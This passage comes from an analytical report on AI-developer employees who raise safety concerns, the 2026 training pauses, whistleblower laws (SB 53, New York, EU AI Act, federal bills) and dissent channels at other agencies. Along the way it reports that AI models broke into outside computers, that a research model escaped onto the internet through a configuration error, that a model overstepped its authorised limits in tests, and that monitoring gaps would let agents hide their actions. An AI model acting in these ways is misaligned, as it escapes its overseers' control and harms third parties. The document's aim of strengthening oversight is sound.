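A company's culture also depends on who works there. One OpenAI employee, writing in an online discussion before the three firings, said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The employee thought that most of them left because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and that Aschenbrenner was the only person OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries. The company had also roughly doubled in size each year, which made it hard to keep a common culture.

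This is close to the earlier model, in which objectors become rarer as a company grows quickly, even though it dismisses nobody. However, it is one employee's impression, and the employee had no figures for how many worried applicants stayed away. "Sidelined" may also include some retaliation, even if company records show an ordinary resignation.

### Steps the companies took

OpenAI and Anthropic also acted on some of their staff's concerns in 2026. In July employees of several AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI. More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch, and over 1,300 by September. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them. In September Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing.

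Both companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, this time for its most capable models, and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

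These steps were real but limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so the first pause did not stop it from building more capable systems. Nobody has published the cost of the pauses. Anthropic paused even though it no longer had a policy that committed it to pausing, so a company may pause without a written promise when the danger has become obvious.

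### What caused these steps

| Step | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|
| Both companies pause some training, August | Their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and employees had published the pacing letter |
| Both chief executives endorse pacing, September | Coxon had resigned |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | A research model had gained limited internet access |
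| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its own researchers had found problems in tests |

The importance of the incidents is clearest from comparing OpenAI's actions before and after the attack on Hugging Face. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring months before the attack saw no new precautions. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks of the attack. The September pause also followed directly from an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get onto the internet.

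Staff objections best explain why OpenAI shelved the release. A model that behaves badly in a private test harms nobody outside the company, so OpenAI could have released it if its researchers had kept quiet. But they objected after a summer of attacks, when executives had more reason to listen, and the same test result might not have stopped a release in the spring.

Outside pressure was also growing. On 10 August, dozens of members of Congress, led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to both companies to demand more information. Casar's office later called OpenAI's response insufficient because the company had not released the logs the members had asked for. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to hurry but also to avoid another attack that might frighten investors.

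The three causes were connected. Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI agreed to a limited one by METR. Korbak pressed OpenAI to give METR enough access and helped it do the work. METR's report alarmed the public, and Coxon described it as a turning point for him. He resigned days later, and within a week both chief executives had endorsed pacing. The attack was the reason for the investigation, but the public might have learned much less about it, or paid less attention, without employees like Korbak and Coxon.

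DT Next reports that independent security researchers found bugs that exposed the internal communications of OpenAI's employees. The researchers say the company initially disregarded them, while OpenAI says it took immediate action. If the researchers are right, OpenAI was slow to respond to security warnings from outsiders as well as from its own employees.

A better test of employees' influence will come if staff object to a model that has not yet caused any trouble. If the company delays that model, the objection will deserve most of the credit. If companies delay models only after attacks, employees mainly influence the response to disasters.

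### After October 2026

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, the day it fired the three researchers. Nothing published connects the two decisions. But for three weeks, outsiders who relied on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

Twenty House Democrats asked Altman in a letter of 29 October to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say exactly what the three researchers had shared and with whom. They set a deadline of 13 November for his answers.

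The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. A company that believes it has never done so will answer no. The lawmakers might learn more by asking how many employees had broken the same rules on sensitive information, and what happened to those who had never objected to anything.

More evidence has emerged that monitoring deserved attention. On 22 October METR and another evaluator said that a trial review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. AI agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. In late October OpenAI also said that when it replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. People who design a monitor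 after an attack know what to look for, so this result probably overstates how well the monitors would catch a new kind of attack. It still suggests that the two employees had asked for something that could have helped.

OpenAI also brought back Aleksander Madry, who had run the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks until the company moved him to other research in 2024. He left in May 2026. In October he announced that he would return to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked him back. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes Madry as saying that AI had entered a different phase since he left, in which safety had to become a central priority. His influence will depend on whether he can delay releases or only advise on them.

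### People who never make the news

Like the news archive of collective actions described earlier, these public cases leave out objections that succeeded without becoming public. A company may not want to announce that it nearly released a model too soon. Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, and his colleagues may have delayed or changed some of those launches without telling anyone outside the company.

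Confidentiality keeps outsiders from seeing failures as well as successes. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings from the trial review. An employee who objects to the design of a new model often can't explain her reasons publicly without revealing how it works. The objections outsiders hear are therefore often the most general, such as a claim that development is too fast, and these are the hardest to check.

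The pacing letter gives a rough idea of how many people share such worries. Wang guessed that its signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. As with the Microsoft letter, the number of signatures doesn't show what everyone else thought. Some who didn't sign may have agreed about the danger but not wanted the US government to manage the pace.

Some employees have probably also heard a colleague's objection, looked at the evidence and decided that the company was right. They have no reason to resign or write an essay, and may think it disloyal to criticise a colleague who did. If an engineer at OpenAI checked a frightening test result and found that another safeguard had caught the problem, the public would probably never hear of it.

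## Laws and company policies that protect people who speak up at AI developers

The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 disagreed with the company about what its rules let them tell outsiders. A whistleblower law should settle such questions in advance. It defines protected disclosures, which are reports an employer may not lawfully punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies usually depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. If it fails any one of these conditions, the person who made it may have no protection.

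To compare the laws, suppose our engineer works on the safety team of an AI developer in San Francisco. She thinks the company rushed the release but knows of no law it has broken, and her evidence is a confidential test log.

### California: only catastrophic dangers count

California's general whistleblower law covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Our engineer knows of no violation, so the whistleblower law doesn't cover her.

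The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law.

The law sets a high bar for such a risk. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

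Our engineer's protection depends on how much harm the model could do, not on how carelessly the company behaved. The break-in in her log is the kind of incident that can qualify, because the model attacked a machine by itself. If the log gives her reason to think the model could do the same to a hospital network, she may well have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic risk. She probably doesn't if the log shows only that her team had two weeks for tests that normally take six.

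*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might too. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is.

Under SB 53, our engineer can take her log to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. But the law doesn't protect her if she shows the log to a journalist or an outside researcher, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Even if SB 53 covered Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired, it would not have protected his conversations with Ryan Greenblatt.

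A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court could read the phrase narrowly enough to leave out part of a safety team, or broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security. Employees who don't qualify can still report violations of the law. California's whistleblower laws don't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A full-time contractor could argue in court that she is really an employee.

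Employers must tell covered employees about these rights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting process, send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

This process deals with two of the failures described earlier, because it requires a reply and gets the objection past middle managers. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were covered and had used such a process, the company would have owed them monthly updates, but not reasons for going ahead.

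LawAI warns that a company can often work out who made a report through SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, particularly if only a few people may use it, and nothing in the law explicitly forbids the company to try. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore lose both her anonymity and her job without having a claim under SB 53.

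LawAI wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained a model with enough computing power for SB 53 to apply. Of the two, only OpenAI was also known to have enough revenue for the stricter duties. Other developers have probably passed both thresholds since then, but outsiders often can't check.

### New York: a new law without whistleblowers and an old one with them

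New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for the same kind of company, originally included whistleblower protections. Legislators removed them in an amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed further changes in March 2026, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not ban retaliation or give individuals a right to sue.

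New York's general whistleblower law would protect our engineer better than SB 53 does. New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022) protects anyone who reports what she reasonably believes to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths, applies to every kind of job, and covers former staff and most individual contractors. If she worked in her company's New York office, the same log would be much more likely to qualify her for protection, though she might still have to argue that breaking into computers endangers public health or safety, and not just data.

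The New York law also protects someone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a dangerous or unlawful activity. DeepMind's union organisers want a similar right to refuse projects, but one that covers moral objections in general.

A New York employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor about a problem, and give the company a reasonable chance to fix it, before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is serious and imminent, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act. Public bodies include regulators, Congress and state legislatures, but not newspapers.

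The RAISE Act will indirectly widen this protection. From January, it will require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbid them from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. An employee who reports a breach of either duty will then be reporting a violation of the law.

### The European Union: a reporting channel open to Americans

The *EU AI Act* applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically apply to these reports until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, began enforcing the Act on the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

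Our engineer would need to report an infringement, so a danger that breaks no law wouldn't qualify. But the Act imposes legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a rushed release might breach one. If her company skipped an assessment that it owed the AI Office, she could object to the haste by reporting that breach, provided she knew European law well enough to notice it.

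The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. An employer that punishes someone after they make a report has to prove that it had another reason. The Directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

People can also report directly to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an online inbox where anyone professionally connected to a model's developer can submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and describe any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

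Employees, contractors and suppliers can all use the tool, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. However, they are protected from retaliation only if their contract is governed by EU law. Our engineer in San Francisco could send her log to the AI Office and expect it to keep her name confidential, but the Directive wouldn't help her if her employer found out. Someone at Google DeepMind in London would normally rely on British law, which lets workers report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if no law is being broken.

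AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, argues that older EU product safety rules may already cover some concerns about AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate complaint tool that people with no professional connection to a developer can use.

### Federal law: a pending bill and a rule about investors

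Six US senators from both parties have proposed a national law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect people who report any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This comes closest to describing our engineer's objection, because it covers both the danger and the company's inadequate response.

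The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, their own supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

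Chuck Grassley, the main sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wants to counter the chilling effect of companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. He tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

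Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill of that name already has most of what a strong law needs, but they want to close some gaps. The bill seems to cover independent contractors who test a developer's models, but it might not cover an employee of a separate testing company, since the developer doesn't pay her directly. It also leaves out reports that a company has broken a state's AI law, because its definition mentions only violations of federal law.

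A different federal proposal could take protection away. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, included its own ban on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Its sponsors later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites a sponsor's office as saying that one of these, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the most powerful models, including California's and New York's. If Congress overrode SB 53 without also banning retaliation, safety staff in California could lose the only law that lets them report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

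US securities law forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements in July 2024 relied on the same rule.

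The SEC protects investors, so it would be interested in our engineer's log only if her company had misled them, perhaps by claiming that it fully tested every model. Reporting to the SEC may become more useful as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, because they will have to describe their risks to investors.

### How the answer changes with the person's job

The table assumes that each person works where the law applies and reports the same rushed release to a government body that the law lists.

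| Law | Safety researcher | Engineer outside the safety team | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic | Protected only for reporting a violation of the law | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| New York | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Same | Usually the same |
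| European Union | Protected if she reports an infringement of the AI Act | Same | Same |
| Proposed federal law | Would be protected if the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger | Same | Same |

A colleague outside the safety team may be the first to notice that something is wrong. The argument for California's narrow definition of who is protected is that people who assess risks for a living will probably make better-informed reports. But investigators can discard a poor report fairly easily, and they never receive a good one that somebody was afraid to make. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes one critic who wanted broad protection and complained that the final text had "winnowed" it to certain people and certain kinds of threat.

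Many of the objections described earlier fall outside these laws. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not cover an objection to Google's Pentagon contract. Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising in ChatGPT involved no catastrophe and no illegal act. Moral objections to lawful conduct are mostly unprotected unless the objector can describe the conduct as a danger to public safety.

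### Proving retaliation

Employers who want to punish an objector rarely write down the reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite the OpenAI executive dismissed after opposing the planned "adult mode". They argue that almost no one could prove her dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will have noticed this. OpenAI denies that her dismissal was connected to her opposition.

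SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. The employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had reported nothing.

Suppose the company fires our engineer for copying her test log to a personal laptop. If her manager had complained about her report the day before, a court might well find that the report contributed to the firing. The company would then need strong evidence that it fires people for copying files. It would probably win if it had fired four other employees for doing so, and probably lose if it had only warned them.

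New York's law gives employees less protection. An employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, and it doesn't need clear and convincing evidence. The court can also order the employee to pay the company's legal fees if it decides that the employee's claim had no basis in law or fact.

LawAI notes that California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the developer far more, particularly if the employee lost valuable shares, but she would have to bring the case herself and spend years on it.

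We can't tell from a law's text how often people win under it, and ECI's survey found widespread retaliation even though many of the countries it covered already had whistleblower laws. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make. The summary would be more informative if it also gave the share of those employees who still worked for the same company a year later.

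### What the companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best existing policy on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the companies could improve by adopting practices their competitors already have.

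The evaluation faulted OpenAI's framework for not guaranteeing anonymity or freedom from retaliation. The framework refers employees to a separate Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI published in 2024, so the omission doesn't show that the company permits retaliation. But employees have to read both documents to learn what protections they have, and OpenAI could weaken one without changing the other.

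The 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the executive responsible for the policy, or to the board if the report was about that executive. The company promised to protect people who reported, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so employees would need to check the current version to see whether these terms still apply.

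Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against staff who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law, and ends by telling them to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. But Sofia Liguori's contract with Google DeepMind forbade her to criticise the company. Staff will reasonably pay more attention to the contract, because a court could enforce it against them.

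A company's promises can also determine which reports the law protects. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework breaks state law, and any employee may report that. Suppose our engineer's company promises in its framework to test each model for four weeks before release. If it releases a model after two weeks, she and a colleague outside the safety team can both report a violation. If the company promises only to test "as appropriate", neither can easily point to a violation.

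Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies used phrases like "as appropriate" or "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Companies have honest reasons for this, since nobody knows exactly which tests the next model will need. But SB 53 gives them another reason to stay vague, because staff can more easily report a broken promise when it is precise. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to contain a few minimum promises.

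### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A test log that shows how a model broke into a computer could help a criminal do the same, and details of a model's design could help a competitor or a foreign government copy it. If each of 2,000 employees could decide alone what was safe to publish, the least careful one could release information that all the others would have kept secret.

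California's legislators accepted much of this argument. Under SB 53, companies may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also keeps employees' reports out of public records, because they might contain information that could endanger people. Some safety organisations, including some that AI companies fund, told the San Francisco Public Press that requiring too much transparency could make it harder for leading developers to compete.

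Publishing a test log could help criminals, which justifies keeping it off the internet but not keeping it from a regulator who can protect it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower protection as a key way to learn more than companies themselves disclose. A confidential report can provide that information without helping criminals.

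Protecting trade secrets does not justify a ban on criticism. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, even if they revealed no trade secrets. A company could protect its secrets by listing what staff may not reveal, such as model designs and working attack methods, while leaving them free to say that a release was rushed.

Companies also have an interest in calling embarrassing facts secret. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a company that redacts a safety document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the original for five years. A regulator could later compare the two versions, but our engineer can't make that comparison public herself. If the attorney general reads her log and does nothing, SB 53 gives her no protected way to tell anyone outside government. The EU's approach seems better here because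 it directs secrets to the authorities first but protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act.

### Too slow to stop a release

In the invented case, the company released the model 11 days after the engineer objected. If she had used the anonymous process that SB 53 requires, her first monthly update could have arrived almost three weeks after the release, and the directors might not have seen her report for three months. The EU's AI Office would have confirmed receipt at about the time of the release, and more than a week later would have told her whether it could handle the case. In New York, she might have spent most of the 11 days giving her supervisor a reasonable chance to fix the problem.

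A faster reply might not have helped either. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. If the company fired the engineer, a court could quickly order it to take her back while her case continued, but that order would not stop the company from releasing the model.

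## Giving objections force: safety teams, dissent channels and outside checks

The law can protect our engineer's job, but it rarely makes her company wait while someone considers her objection. Several US government agencies have given their staff formal ways to disagree. Some of these agencies pause the disputed action until they have answered the objection, while others go ahead with it.

### A reply without a pause

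The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, after complaints that officials had suppressed doubts about the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can write to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which must acknowledge the message within two working days and should normally send a full answer within 30 to 60. The rules forbid retaliation, but they don't require the department to suspend the policy while it considers the message.

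In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a cable in which he and his colleagues protested their government's silence over mass killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats in Kabul warned in a cable that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state said he had read the cable and replied. The Taliban took Kabul about a month after the warning.

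Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels for reporting disagreement, which make sure leaders know about it, from channels for resolving it. The Dissent Channel is closer to the first kind. It still gives objectors more than Leo Szilard had in 1945, when nobody was obliged to answer his petition. But a deadline of 30 working days for a reply to Szilard would have fallen after the bombing of Hiroshima.

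### The nuclear regulator's panels

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, tries harder to settle disagreements. Its staff can refuse to endorse a draft document, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, staff and contractors can file a Differing Professional Opinion. NRC (2015) defines this as a "conscientious expression of a judgment" that differs from the agency's view on a technical, legal or policy issue. Someone with a moral objection could therefore present it as a disagreement about policy.

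The procedure has four steps:

1. The objector files a written opinion. A surrogate can represent someone who wants to stay anonymous.
2. A panel of at least three people examines it. The objector may nominate one of them.
3. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides.
4. The objector may appeal.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a 2017 case in which the panel reported on 5 June, the manager decided on 28 June, and the agency published the objections, the report and the decision on 21 July. This process came much closer to meeting Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a legitimate decision than anything the staff at Google or OpenAI received.

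However, the agency's position normally stands while the panel reviews an objection. In July 2013, Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner had dealt with new evidence about nearby earthquake faults. A panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck may well have been wrong, but the reactors kept running for those 14 months and would have done so even if he had been right.

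The agency has long tried to speed up the process. NRC (2002) recommended adding an appeal, limiting the process to 120 days, and giving recognition to people who file. NRC (2023) introduced a rapid procedure and new time goals. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still asked for faster answers, and for ways to settle disagreements before they reach senior managers. The alliance promotes new reactors, so it has its own reasons to want a quicker regulator, but objectors would benefit too.

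Retaliation is harder to measure. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% of participants in an internal survey said they had received poor performance reviews after filing formal objections. That may be only a few people, because staff filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences a year between 2007 and 2019. Some might also have received poor reviews even if they had not objected.

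Surveys of the wider workforce are more informative. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in 2015 only 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Another page by the same advocacy group, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, says only 15% would raise a safety concern through a Differing Professional Opinion. Some of the other 85% may prefer to talk to their boss. But the group says the NRC has intervened at power plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation than at the agency.

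The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* called non-concurrence a valuable tool and found that the agency generally ran the process as intended. This is consistent with the surveys, since managers can follow every step of a procedure and still resent the person who started it.

### Overruling an engineer by name

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. The authority would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA set one up and later reorganised it, partly by giving the role to senior engineers at each of its centres.

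In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's chief, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued publicly that he was risking the vehicle but not the crew, who could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, partly for the same reason. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

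One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, just as the shuttle's first 24 flights didn't show that its seals were sound. But he knew about the objection and answered it, and everyone knew who had made the decision. The officials in charge of the Challenger launch, by contrast, didn't know that engineers still objected.

### The reviewer who kept thalidomide off the market

In September 1960 an American drug company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, reviewed the application. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey told the company that its evidence of safety was incomplete, which halted the 60-day period. When the company sent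 more data, a new 60-day period began, and she objected again.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage. She asked the company for more evidence, including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company repeatedly complained to her superiors, but they supported her. That November doctors abroad connected thalidomide with severe birth defects, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide.

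Kelsey hadn't predicted the birth defects when she first objected, and she didn't need to, because the company had to show that thalidomide was safe. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had ended up having to show that Challenger was unsafe. Congress strengthened the requirement on drug companies in 1962 by ending automatic approval.

Frances Kelsey's authority at the FDA covered sales of thalidomide but not trials. The company seeking approval had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to test on patients, and some American children were born with the defects it had caused abroad. An AI developer could leave a similar gap by giving its safety team control over releases but not over internal use. Internal use can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

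### Whether the action waits

| Procedure | What happens while people disagree | Who can end the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel | The policy continues | Senior officials, who owe a reply |
| NRC's Differing Professional Opinion | The agency's position normally stands | A senior manager, subject to appeal |
| NASA's technical authority | The launch waits for a decision | The head of the agency, by overruling named officials |
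| FDA review in 1960–62 | The drug stays off the market | The reviewer and her superiors |

If an action can go ahead while an objection to it is unresolved, managers can win by delaying their answer, but if the objection stops the action, they have a reason to answer quickly. This difference between advisory and binding authority probably explains more about these cases than the courage of the people in them, since Blood was at least as brave as Kelsey.

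Four well-known cases can't prove this, and they concern very different decisions. A diplomat who suspended foreign policy would be overriding an elected government, whereas Kelsey was deciding whether one company had met a legal standard. Her power also depended on her superiors, who could have given in to the company but didn't.

Under NASA's 2006 arrangement, an objection has more force than advice but less than a veto. It holds up the action until a named senior person overrules it and gives reasons. This arrangement suits an AI developer because the company can still act when the objector is mistaken, but an executive can't proceed without hearing the objection.

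### Designing an internal safety team

A company can tell its safety team that the team has great influence without giving it the power to delay anything. The details below show whether a team has that power.

| | A team that can only advise | A team whose objections count |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The head of product | The chief executive and a committee of the board |
| Budget | Product managers can cut it at any time | The board sets staff and computing power for the year |
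| Access to models | The finished model, shortly before launch | Every major version, and logs of internal use |
| Release date | The team comments on it | The release waits for the team's signature |
| Dismissal | The usual manager decides | The board's committee must agree |
| Being overruled | Any executive can proceed after consulting the team | Only the chief executive can proceed, in writing |

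The safety team's control over the release date matters most, but it would achieve little alone. Without access, the team won't find the problem. It also won't finish its tests if it lacks computing power, as Jan Leike said happened at OpenAI. If the head of product can dismiss the team's leader, the leader may approve whatever he is given.

Suppose our engineer's company adopts the stronger arrangements, and her team refuses to sign because the monitor missed an intrusion. The chief executive can order a fix, or write that she is proceeding because a second monitor caught the intrusion. The engineer can test that claim that afternoon. If the chief executive has no such reason and still wants to proceed, she has to sign an explanation she is much less comfortable giving.

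This doesn't help if the engineer's own team leader dismisses her concern. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals for a future AI project run by the US government would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. That person might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line.

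Short halts make it practical to give many people this power. Suppose 100 engineers each stop a training run by mistake once every two years. The resulting 50 stops a year would take up about two days of training time if each lasted an hour, but 100 weeks, more than the whole year, if each lasted two weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse also recognises that someone could use the power for sabotage, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause that others must review quickly.

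Urgent warnings also need a faster route than ordinary complaints. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send intelligence about urgent threats to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. If news of an escaped model would take a month to reach an AI developer's chief executive, the developer could fix this by giving staff a phone number to call.

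### The review body that Turner proposed

Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, has published the proposal that he couldn't get the company to assess. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* sets two limits on what a company will supply to governments. A person must control each decision to use force, and nobody may use the company's AI to profile people in bulk who aren't already under individual investigation.

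A seven-member body would check contracts against these limits. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that work on government contracts. The seventh would come from outside AI research, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. The body would have ten working days to review a sensitive contract before the company signed it, and could take ten more.

The body couldn't veto a contract, but if it found that one broke the limits, the contract would have to wait until the chief scientist or chief executive either began to fix the problem or explained in writing why the company would proceed. If at least six members still objected after reading the explanation, or at least five for a contract involving the use of force, they would send the dispute to a committee of the company's board.

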